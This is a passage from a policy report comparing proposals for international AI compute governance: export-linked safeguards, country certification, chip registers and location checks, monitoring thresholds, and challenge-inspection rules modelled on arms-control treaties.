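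The agency would have little power of its own to enforce compliance, so Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that didn't meet the agency's safeguards. They could reconsider if that state later complied. The NPT links nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards in a similar way.

This arrangement needs few active members because, according to Belfield, the key suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He argues that these governments would have their own reasons to take part, because a "compute haven" with lax rules could undercut their companies and expose them to unsafe models. Importers would have to keep complying to get new chips, since chips go out of date within a few years and a developer can't compete for long with old ones.

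Belfield acknowledges that a ban on exports encourages smuggling and pushes excluded countries to make their own chips, but he answers that existing export controls already create these incentives. He also warns that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divides states into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. Other countries have long made the same complaint about the NPT. China might see the agreement as hostile, but he replies that current controls cut China off, while his scheme would at least let it regain access if it gave verifiable assurances.

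That offer depends on the United States giving up some discretion, because it alone now judges whether a country's export controls are good enough. An agency with published safeguards would tell importing countries what they had to do and make it harder to refuse them for unrelated reasons. Importers would gain from this, but it is less clear why the United States would agree while its own controls still work.

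The proposal also fits some breaches better than others. Belfield wants inspections to focus on the largest clusters, to limit the burden on companies and protect trade secrets. The 2,000 chips in C would need four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the agency would have little reason to inspect them. His whole scheme assumes that the most capable models will keep needing far more compute than anyone can hide. He accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms became much more efficient or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

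### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments instead of companies. It would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. To give countries a reason to seek certification, other states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell them AI chips.

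Belfield compares this with the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering, and with the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. He thinks it differs from his own agency only in degree, because a body that certifies countries can still look at individual companies, and one that inspects companies still relies on national regulators.

In the hypothetical case, certification would put most of the responsibility on C. Its regulator would have to find the undeclared chips and act against the operator. If the regulator regularly failed to do this, C could lose its certificate, and companies throughout its economy would then lose customers abroad. Governments would have a strong reason to build competent regulators, and no foreign inspector would have to enter a data centre.

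However, members would be reluctant to restrict trade with a whole country because of one building, especially if they depended on that country for other goods. Certification therefore seems better suited to persistent neglect than to a single training run that will finish in two weeks.

### Audits and registers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

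Unlike MIRI's draft, this treaty would let a large run continue if the audits went well, so much depends on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues report the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about who should have to prove what. Righetti wants tests that would clearly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that it is safe. While the tests remain poor, Righetti's approach would seldom lead to a pause, and Miotti and Wasil's might lead to one nearly every time.

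The same review shows little agreement about where oversight should start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets the threshold at 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of peak would reach in about a month. Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. Some proposals add a higher limit, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. In nearly all the proposals, the thresholds are expected to change as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise theirs.

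The mildest design comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its paper *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* calls on the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, which all countries could join and would govern together. Owners of large clusters in member states would report where the clusters are, how powerful they are, who rents them and for what kind of work. They would also have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The consortium would keep this information in a Global Compute Registry, assess the economic, social and environmental effects of compute use, and develop standards.

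A register of this kind would help with the cluster in C. If B and C both belonged, the firm would have to declare its chips and name its French or Chinese customer. But the proposal has no penalty for a country that stays out or an owner that files nothing, and CFG leaves control over access to compute to a possible later organisation. Membership in the consortium would require little, so more countries might join, including some that would never accept foreign inspectors, but countries with something to hide probably would not.

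### A club, a treaty body or national regulators

These differences stem from a disagreement about who should hold the power to enforce. Some proposals give it to a small club of powerful states, some to a body that any country can join, and others leave it with national regulators under common standards.

A club can act quickly and has leverage. Maas and Villalobos note that groups such as the G7 can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on much. Belfield's five chip suppliers could set conditions for access to new chips without waiting for the rest of the world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a club for a different purpose, to build human-level AI jointly. Its members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands,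 Japan and South Korea.

However, many chips are in countries that would not be members. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns of a verification system that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". A government in C's position might cooperate only as far as it had to. A club that excluded China would leave out the only other country with models near the frontier. The Indian Express column points out that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models that anyone can download. Supporters can reply that the club may admit new members later and that access to chips gives other countries a reason to apply. This argument is convincing only while the club's chips are much better than the alternatives.

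In an open treaty body, each country would consent to inspections when it joined and would have a say in the rules. CFG argues that coordinated action will be impossible without major countries outside the G7, such as China. The idea gained political support on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders endorsed it. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross defined capability thresholds. The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

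The UN's work on cybersecurity suggests how long international agreement could take. Government experts first met in 2004 and didn't produce their 11 voluntary norms until 2015, and the permanent UN forum that now continues the work still can't bind anyone. The Indian Express column concludes from this that the main adversaries must take part, but that a ten-year search for consensus is too slow for AI. It therefore proposes that national law bind the companies, while an international body uses compute monitoring to verify only the most capable systems.

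Harmonised national regulation needs the fewest new institutions, and several AI safety institutes already work together. States would also give up less control, so more of them might agree. But a government that profits from data centres has reasons not to look closely at them. Trager and colleagues propose that outsiders assess each country's regulator, and that the country lose trade if its regulator fails. Small and medium-sized countries would take that threat seriously, but a large economy might reasonably expect its partners to back down.

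The choice depends partly on the rule. National regulators can handle late registrations, but a ban on short training runs works only if C has agreed in advance to a quick shutdown. Belfield's proposal, in which chip-exporting countries make that agreement a condition of sale, is probably the most realistic way to get it. An open body could then give importers a say in the standards, while national regulators would do most of the daily work. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicts several overlapping institutions instead of a single one.

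| Design | Who belongs | What rule | Which body does what | Why join and comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval above 10^22; declared sites above 16 H100-equivalents | Executive Council governs; technical body keeps the register and coordinates checks | Access to chips and infrastructure; sanctions on states that refuse |
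| Finke | NATO states and China | Limit on training compute for a fixed term, with gradual increases afterwards | New organisation specifies when development can safely go further | Reputation; a right to withdraw |
| Belfield | Chip-exporting states and, most likely, other US allies | National rules for runs at around 10^26 FLOP, under common safeguards | Agency sets safeguards and checks companies and sites; exporters withhold chips | Continued supply of new chips |
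| Trager and colleagues | States with certified regulation | Common standards for national oversight, from 10^24 FLOP | Organisation certifies countries; national regulators supervise companies | Access to trade and AI chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States that sign the treaty and take part in the network of institutes | Audits above a compute threshold | Network of safety institutes oversees audits and can pause development | Less pressure to neglect safety in order to compete |
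| CFG | Any state, with initial backing from the G7 | Owners report large clusters and their users | Consortium keeps the register and writes standards | Shared information and a say in standards; no penalty |

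## What would joint monitoring have to show?

All of these designs need evidence that every sizeable group of AI chips is in the scheme and that nobody is using those chips for anything the rules forbid. A complete record of activity in declared data centres is of little use if a member keeps other chips elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten split the work into three problems: bringing new chips under monitoring, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used to break the rules. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings, then asked whether each measure would still work as the clusters that matter get smaller. The proposals concentrate on chips that are already under monitoring. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for undeclared chips will probably fail first, because in the other two cases inspectors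 know that the chips exist. They considered only technical feasibility, but legal, commercial or sovereignty problems could stop a scheme sooner.

In practice, monitoring would have five steps, and different people have the evidence at each one.

| Step | Who has the data | What a foreign inspector could see | What could stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip factories, memory makers, packaging plants | How many AI chips leave, and of what type | Chip designs and manufacturing methods |
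| Registration | Owners and national regulators | The register, and a sample of the chips on site | Most sales records |
| Transfer | Sellers, buyers and customs offices | Notices, shipments and a chip's rough position | Prices and contract terms |
| Undeclared sites | Electricity companies, builders, staff, intelligence agencies | Satellite images, and the building if the host state or a treaty allows it | Names of informants |
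| Use | Data centre operators and their customers | Cabling, power use and the results of checks | Code, training data and model weights |

### Counting chips at the factory

Counting chips at the factory gives inspectors a total to compare with every later figure. It is also the easiest step, because so few plants are involved. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. They catalogue verification methods, drawing on published research and discussions with experts, and roughly estimate each method's feasibility and development time. They assume a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

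Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction house AI chips. Developers may also learn to train one model across many buildings, which would make the size of any single building less important.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor AI chips from the manufacture of the processor and its memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation at a declared site. Production would stop at any plant they couldn't monitor. The same factories make smartphone chips, but experts can easily tell the two apart because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

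The draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. The treaty provided for 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the site. A similar arrangement would protect chip designs and production methods. But chips are much smaller than missiles, and inspectors could tell little about what a chip can do by looking at it, so they would probably also need the factory's test and packing records.

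*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, not from a panel of experts, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He rates the monitoring of chip factories as deployable now and full production controls as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

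China is building its own chip supply chain, so a count in Taiwan and South Korea would be incomplete unless China also admitted monitors. A secret factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide.

### Registering owners and locations

A register records who owns each chip and which building it is in. The draft treaty would require each entry to give the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would collect this information from owners and compare it with the sales records of chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. International inspectors could check samples of those records, so companies wouldn't have to show foreign officials their full customer lists.

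This comparison might be enough to expose the hypothetical cluster in C. The supplier has a record of the sale of 2,000 H100-equivalents to the firm in B, but no register lists them. Investigators would then know whom to question, even if they did not know where the chips were.

The owners of AI chips are much easier to trace than the buildings that house them. Epoch AI linked most frontier AI chips to an owner, but it had identified the buildings for only 15% of them, or about 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so governments that can demand answers from owners should do considerably better.

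Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers. They could leave cameras behind to show whether anyone removes chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could have a register and begin these counts within a year, given the political will. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates a chip registry as near-term and physical inspection as deployable now, though inspection takes a lot of staff.

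To keep the number of visits manageable, the draft treaty would have many small owners move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach every site from an airport with scheduled international flights within 12 hours.

The plan in the draft's appendix is slower than the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but registering those between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. The plan is probably more realistic. Most chips are in the largest sites, so monitoring would cover most of the world's AI compute long before it covered most clusters.

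### Following chips after the sale

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of any domestic or international transfer, and approval from the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors could watch the move, and for international shipments both governments would have to agree on the route and confirm arrival. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

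These rules don't address chips that went missing earlier. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how little is known. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, analysts can already use trade statistics to identify countries through which chips reach restricted buyers. Investigators can use this information to decide which trade routes to examine, but not to identify specific warehouses.

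Chips could also be used to verify their location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that reply would show that the chip wasn't in Beijing, but ruling out Singapore would require a much faster one. Using several servers gives a better estimate of the chip's location.

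The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The method also protects trade secrets, since the inspector learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it is computing. But the result is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable governments, and they expect a dependable version to take two to four years.

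### Finding undeclared sites

Some chips may never be declared, and the sales records may be missing or false. Inspectors then have to find the building that houses the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten studied what distinguishes data centres of different sizes from neighbouring buildings, and found that cooling was the best clue.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. It could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling equipment that is normal only on much larger ones. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 has nothing unusual on the outside. The cluster in C, at about 2.5 megawatts plus cooling, is in the range that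 is difficult to detect. The four sites that the image classifier missed had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity companies can also help identify data centres, which use power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. The number of candidates also rises quickly when smaller sites are included. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign inspector would need C's cooperation to see the electricity records. The inspector would also need permission to fly aircraft in the country's airspace, but not to use satellites.

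For smaller sites, people are likely to be a better source of information than sensors. Data centres need builders, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might report a site, although a small site has fewer employees who could do so. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. These ratings are judgements, not measured success rates.

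Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest an upper limit based on production figures. Once researchers have traced the chips that are reasonably easy to trace, perhaps a million remain, so no secret cluster can be larger than that. This limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites than published research suggests.

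The search for hidden sites should get easier if the earlier steps work. Once inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, those sites can contain only chips sold before the agreement, which become outdated within a few years. Each year without a register makes the search harder by adding to the stock of untracked chips.

### Which clusters are small enough to ignore?

Inspectors could not visit every office with a few AI chips, so a monitoring scheme needs a size limit below which clusters can safely be left alone. The draft treaty sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents. One can check that choice by calculating how long someone would need to break the rules with a cluster of that size.

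At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume 50% of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their estimates are 7.3 days and two years.

On either estimate, a cluster this small is a poor way to carry out a banned training run. After five years, the developer would have a model trained on obsolete chips with a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, and inspectors would have had five years to learn about the run. Leaving such clusters unmonitored spares universities, small companies and hobbyists a lot of trouble at little risk.

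Larger clusters are a different matter:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | No |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | No |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably, unless someone hides it |

Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, monitors would have to look for clusters of 1,000 chips, which they couldn't count on satellites to find. They would depend on sales records, declarations and informants to find clusters of about 100 to 10,000 chips. Monitoring would be much easier at 10^26 FLOP, the level Belfield proposes for regulating large runs, because 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach it. Inspectors could then concentrate on sites that are nearly large enough for satellites to find. States that want a strict limit therefore have to accept more intrusive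 monitoring.

The 16-chip limit already looks weak for enforcing one of the draft's own rules. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about six months.

Better algorithms would weaken it further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, 16 chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP model in 20 months after one year of progress, and in about ten weeks after three years. To preserve the original five-year margin, governments would have to lower the limit to five chips after one year and to two after two years. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight, but they chose 16 partly because lower limits are so hard to enforce.

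The calculation also assumes that each cluster works alone. If 125 of them cooperated without losing speed, they would equal the 2,000 chips in C and could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The draft covers this case by counting chips as one cluster if they work on a task together or if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second. Enforcing that rule is harder, because inspectors would have to notice cooperation between sites they don't normally visit.

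Training over slow connections used to be impractical, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It isn't clear that this approach can keep up with the most advanced models. The study also discusses a more radical objection, that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such computing. That objection seems too strong while large training runs still need thousands of specialised chips. A buyer of 2,000 chips still has to get them from somewhere, which is another reason to count them at the factory.

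### Checking what declared chips do

Suppose that C registers the cluster after all. Inspectors now know where the chips are and have to find out whether anyone is using them for a banned training run. They can rule one out without a full history of the chips' use by showing that the time nobody can account for is too short for such a run. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting.

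The standard is still demanding. 2,000 H100s provide 17.5 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak needs about 700,000 of those, or 4%. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for at least 96% of its chips' time. With 100,000 H100s, the figure rises above 99.9%.

Cloud companies already record much of what inspectors would want, including how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity those chips use. A national regulator can ask for these records, but a rival government has less reason to trust them because the operator or its host state could alter them. The records are therefore probably more useful for domestic regulation than for a treaty.

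Software can also guess the type of work from such data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies to cooperative customers, and researchers haven't systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work. If the errors affected 5% of chip-hours, they would already exceed the 4% margin for the cluster in C.

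#### Repeating part of the work

A stronger check is to repeat some of the declared work. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, including the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors choose parts of the log and rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match the snapshots, the chips did that work. Ideally, the inspectors learn only whether the results match, and the code and the model remain secret.

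The difficulty is that both governments have to believe the trusted data centre won't leak some of their most sensitive information, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies the related cryptographic proofs of training as still requiring research and development.

#### Limiting the connections

Inspectors could check the cables instead of the code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run normally requires. Inspectors could examine the network equipment and use cameras to confirm that nobody changed it.

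Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if states need verification soon, because it works with existing chips. It would interfere with some legitimate uses, such as generating video. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more sceptical and cites a warning that new training methods need far less communication between chips.

How well slow connections work as a safeguard also depends on the training limit. A single group of 128 H100s with no outside connection could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, but would need more than six years to reach 10^25. Slow connections are therefore a reasonable safeguard for a rule at 10^25 FLOP or above, but a doubtful one for the ban in the draft treaty.

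#### Measuring on the chip

The most direct method would be a meter on the chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they aren't secure against tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips have them.

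A separate secure processor might be quicker to deploy. It would sit next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure that reveals or resists tampering, and record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Each side would have to be confident that the other hadn't built in a secret weakness. Some versions could also license or disable chips, so they could be used for enforcement as well as monitoring.

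### Technology or access

Of the 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, those that a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. The study's timeline for on-chip meters, proofs of training and enforcement built into hardware is six to eight years or more. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries and become harder to monitor. This finding mainly concerns the last step of monitoring, which is tracking how chips are used. Physical inspection is an exception because it is available now and well suited to a treaty.

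Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They examined five families of possible agreements, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI development, under deliberately difficult assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover even those uses. They conclude that under these conditions states can't verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

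One proposed scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. It wouldn't require a new generation of AI chips, which may explain its shorter timetable. Both forecasts are uncertain because nobody has run such a system at scale.

States that want an agreement sooner can use people in place of the missing technology. The draft treaty provides for continuous on-site monitoring, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. There is some precedent in the work of the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide.

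Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less foreign access there, but they admit that other members might find this unfair. C would have a simpler choice for commercial sites over the next several years. It could let foreign inspectors work inside them, or accept only rules on where chips are and who owns them, which inspectors can check with far less access.

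## Who would establish that a rule was broken?

Monitoring produces evidence, but someone has to judge it. If sales records point to the undeclared cluster in the hypothetical state C, someone must decide whether to question C about the chips, whether inspectors may enter the building, and whether what they find amounts to a breach. A mistaken question leads to a few days of paperwork, but a mistaken inspection may expose trade secrets, and a mistaken verdict may lead to sanctions against an innocent country.

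Each decision could fall to a technical secretariat (permanent expert staff who answer to the organisation, not to a government), to a council of member states, or to the state that suspects a violation.

| Decision | Technical secretariat | Council of states | Accusing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Has the declarations and can spot gaps, but may hesitate to confront a powerful member | Slow, and members may protect their friends | Has its own intelligence and a motive to look, but may want to harass a rival |
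| Enter a site | Can send experts quickly, though few states would give officials this power unchecked | Can stop abusive requests, but also justified ones | Would act fastest, but might use the visit to spy |
| Declare a breach | Understands the evidence best, but has little political weight | Can commit governments to its verdict, though members may vote by alliance | Judges its own case |

Asking a question takes little effort, so any member should be able to do it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a member can question another through the treaty's Executive Council, and the other state has 10 days to answer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows 48 hours, according to the text published by CTBTO, the organisation that would carry it out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days, which they accept may still be too long. If A learned of the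 cluster in C on day ten and the answer took five days, it would arrive just as a run of 10^24 FLOP finished. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by letting a member request an inspection without waiting for an answer.

Under both existing treaties, inspectors report what they found and how much access they had, and the council of states considers whether a breach occurred. This division makes sense for compute too, because inspectors don't have to accuse a government, and governments that want to excuse an ally have to do so despite a written technical report that every member has received.

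### Who can stop an inspection?

The two treaties differ most over how inspectors gain entry. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The head of the secretariat checks that the request is complete and prepares a team, which may arrive 12 hours after the accused state receives notice. The council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and three quarters of all its members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

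The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states in the dispute have seats, those votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection continues if nine of them abstain or vote against stopping it.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it. The two states in the dispute may speak but not vote, so if both have seats, 20 of the other 49 members can prevent the inspection by voting no or not voting. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accused state needs almost the same number of votes to stop an inspection. A government that abstains to avoid offending either side therefore helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty.

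A test-ban inspection becomes harder to stop once it has started. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it. No state has been able to use these rules, because the treaty is not yet in force.

The test-ban procedure gives the accused up to 72 hours to explain itself before the vote, and inspectors must then give at least 24 hours' notice. That delay is tolerable for a nuclear explosion, which leaves traces underground. It would also do limited harm to a rule on registering chips, since moving 2,000 of them means loading some 250 heavy servers onto trucks, which satellites may record. But an operator who broke a ban on training runs could copy the model elsewhere and wipe the logs within hours, so such a ban needs something closer to the chemical weapons rule.

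### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

No state has ever used the chemical weapons rule, although members have accused one another of breaches. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its Guantanamo Bay base. Governments rarely explain why they did not ask for an inspection, but the text of Article IX suggests several reasons.

The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal its sources or methods, and it also risks embarrassment. The accused may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and can offer alternatives to full access. If the inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could present their report as proof of innocence. The council would also consider whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection, and could make it bear some of the cost. Every member has the same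 right, so the accuser might soon face a request to inspect one of its own laboratories.

States also have less confrontational options. International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, has its own staff to investigate alleged chemical attacks and can deploy them in under 24 hours. After an attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States chose force and bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

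The threat of an inspection may have persuaded some states to answer questions or to comply, so disuse doesn't show that the rule is worthless. But the longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the next request will seem. Some officials and outside analysts have warned that the rule will lose its power to deter if nobody uses it.

A compute treaty could reduce this problem by making visits routine. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals. If every member expected several visits a year, some at sites drawn by lot, a visit would no longer amount to an accusation. Violations may also be harder to hide, because a room with thousands of chips is difficult to empty overnight. But the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, would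 strongly fear retaliation.

### The veto in the draft treaty

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is modeled on the chemical weapons rule but changes who can stop an inspection. Any member may request one if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must then approve it by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory or an ally's, while C could not because it has no seat.

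The accused has another chance to delay, because both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The draft tells the Coalition Technical Body to maintain lists of acceptable inspectors, which should limit such delays. Once the council approves an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

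The consensus rule also applies when the council decides whether a member broke the treaty, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely mainly on their own intelligence in any case. A veto would surely make the other side more suspicious, but it would leave the other members with no official finding to act on.

Excluding the accused from the vote would not fix this. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone. Excluding both sides, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would leave nobody to decide. A neutral decision needs more members, but each new member would also get a veto unless the council stopped deciding by consensus.

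### False alarms

Even an honest council would often face misleading evidence. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres and 10 of them break the rule. A remote test that catches 90% of the violators but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites would flag 9 guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be genuine, even though the test sounds accurate, because innocent sites are so much more common.

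Inspectors can apply a second test to the flagged sites. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 8 guilty sites and 2 or 3 innocent ones remain, and about 77% of the alarms are genuine. However, two of the ten violators now go undetected instead of one.

The assumption that the tests err independently is optimistic. A cryptocurrency mine, for instance, might trigger false alarms in both a test of electricity records and a test of cooling equipment. If the second test also flagged half of the innocent sites that the first had flagged, only about 25% of the remaining alarms would be genuine. A sales record or an informant would be more useful than another sensor, because it is likely to be wrong for different reasons.

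The results also depend on how common cheating is. If only one of the 1,000 sites broke the rule, about 2% of alarms would be genuine after one test and about a quarter after two. If a treaty deters most violations, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false.

Under the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors would need about three years to visit every site flagged by the first test. They could visit the 10 or 11 sites flagged by both tests within one year, which may be reason enough to run the second test.

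### How certain should the council be?

How much certainty each decision needs depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a site is in breach, L the harm from missing a real breach, and C the harm from acting against an innocent site. Acting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, if p exceeds C ÷ (C + L). If a missed breach is ten times as harmful as a needless inspection, inspectors should enter whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. On that assumption, even a single alarm in the example would justify a visit if inspectors had the time. If a mistaken verdict does as much harm as a missed breach, the council should wait until a breach is more likely than not.

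Governments couldn't agree on exact values for L and C, but the comparison shows why one standard of proof shouldn't cover all the decisions. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't specify how certain the council must be before it finds a breach. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same gap, and it also requires fewer approvals for its most dangerous step than for an inspection visit. A visit requires credible information and the consent of both powers. But under Article XII, any single member with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may take protective action, which can include sabotage or military force, and the council reviews it only afterwards.

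A treaty could specify what evidence would prove each kind of violation. For the cluster in C, a physical count of 2,000 chips at an address missing from the register would prove that the chips were undeclared. Proving an illegal training run would require more evidence, such as operating logs that inspectors had checked against the hardware.

An accused state can rarely prove its innocence. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily show inspectors a declared site but can hardly show that no secret site exists. Even so, it is better to treat a refusal of access as a separate breach, of the duty to admit inspectors, than as a confession. The council could establish that breach within a day, without claiming to know what was in the building. A state may also refuse for reasons other than guilt. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors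 because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

### Secret intelligence as evidence

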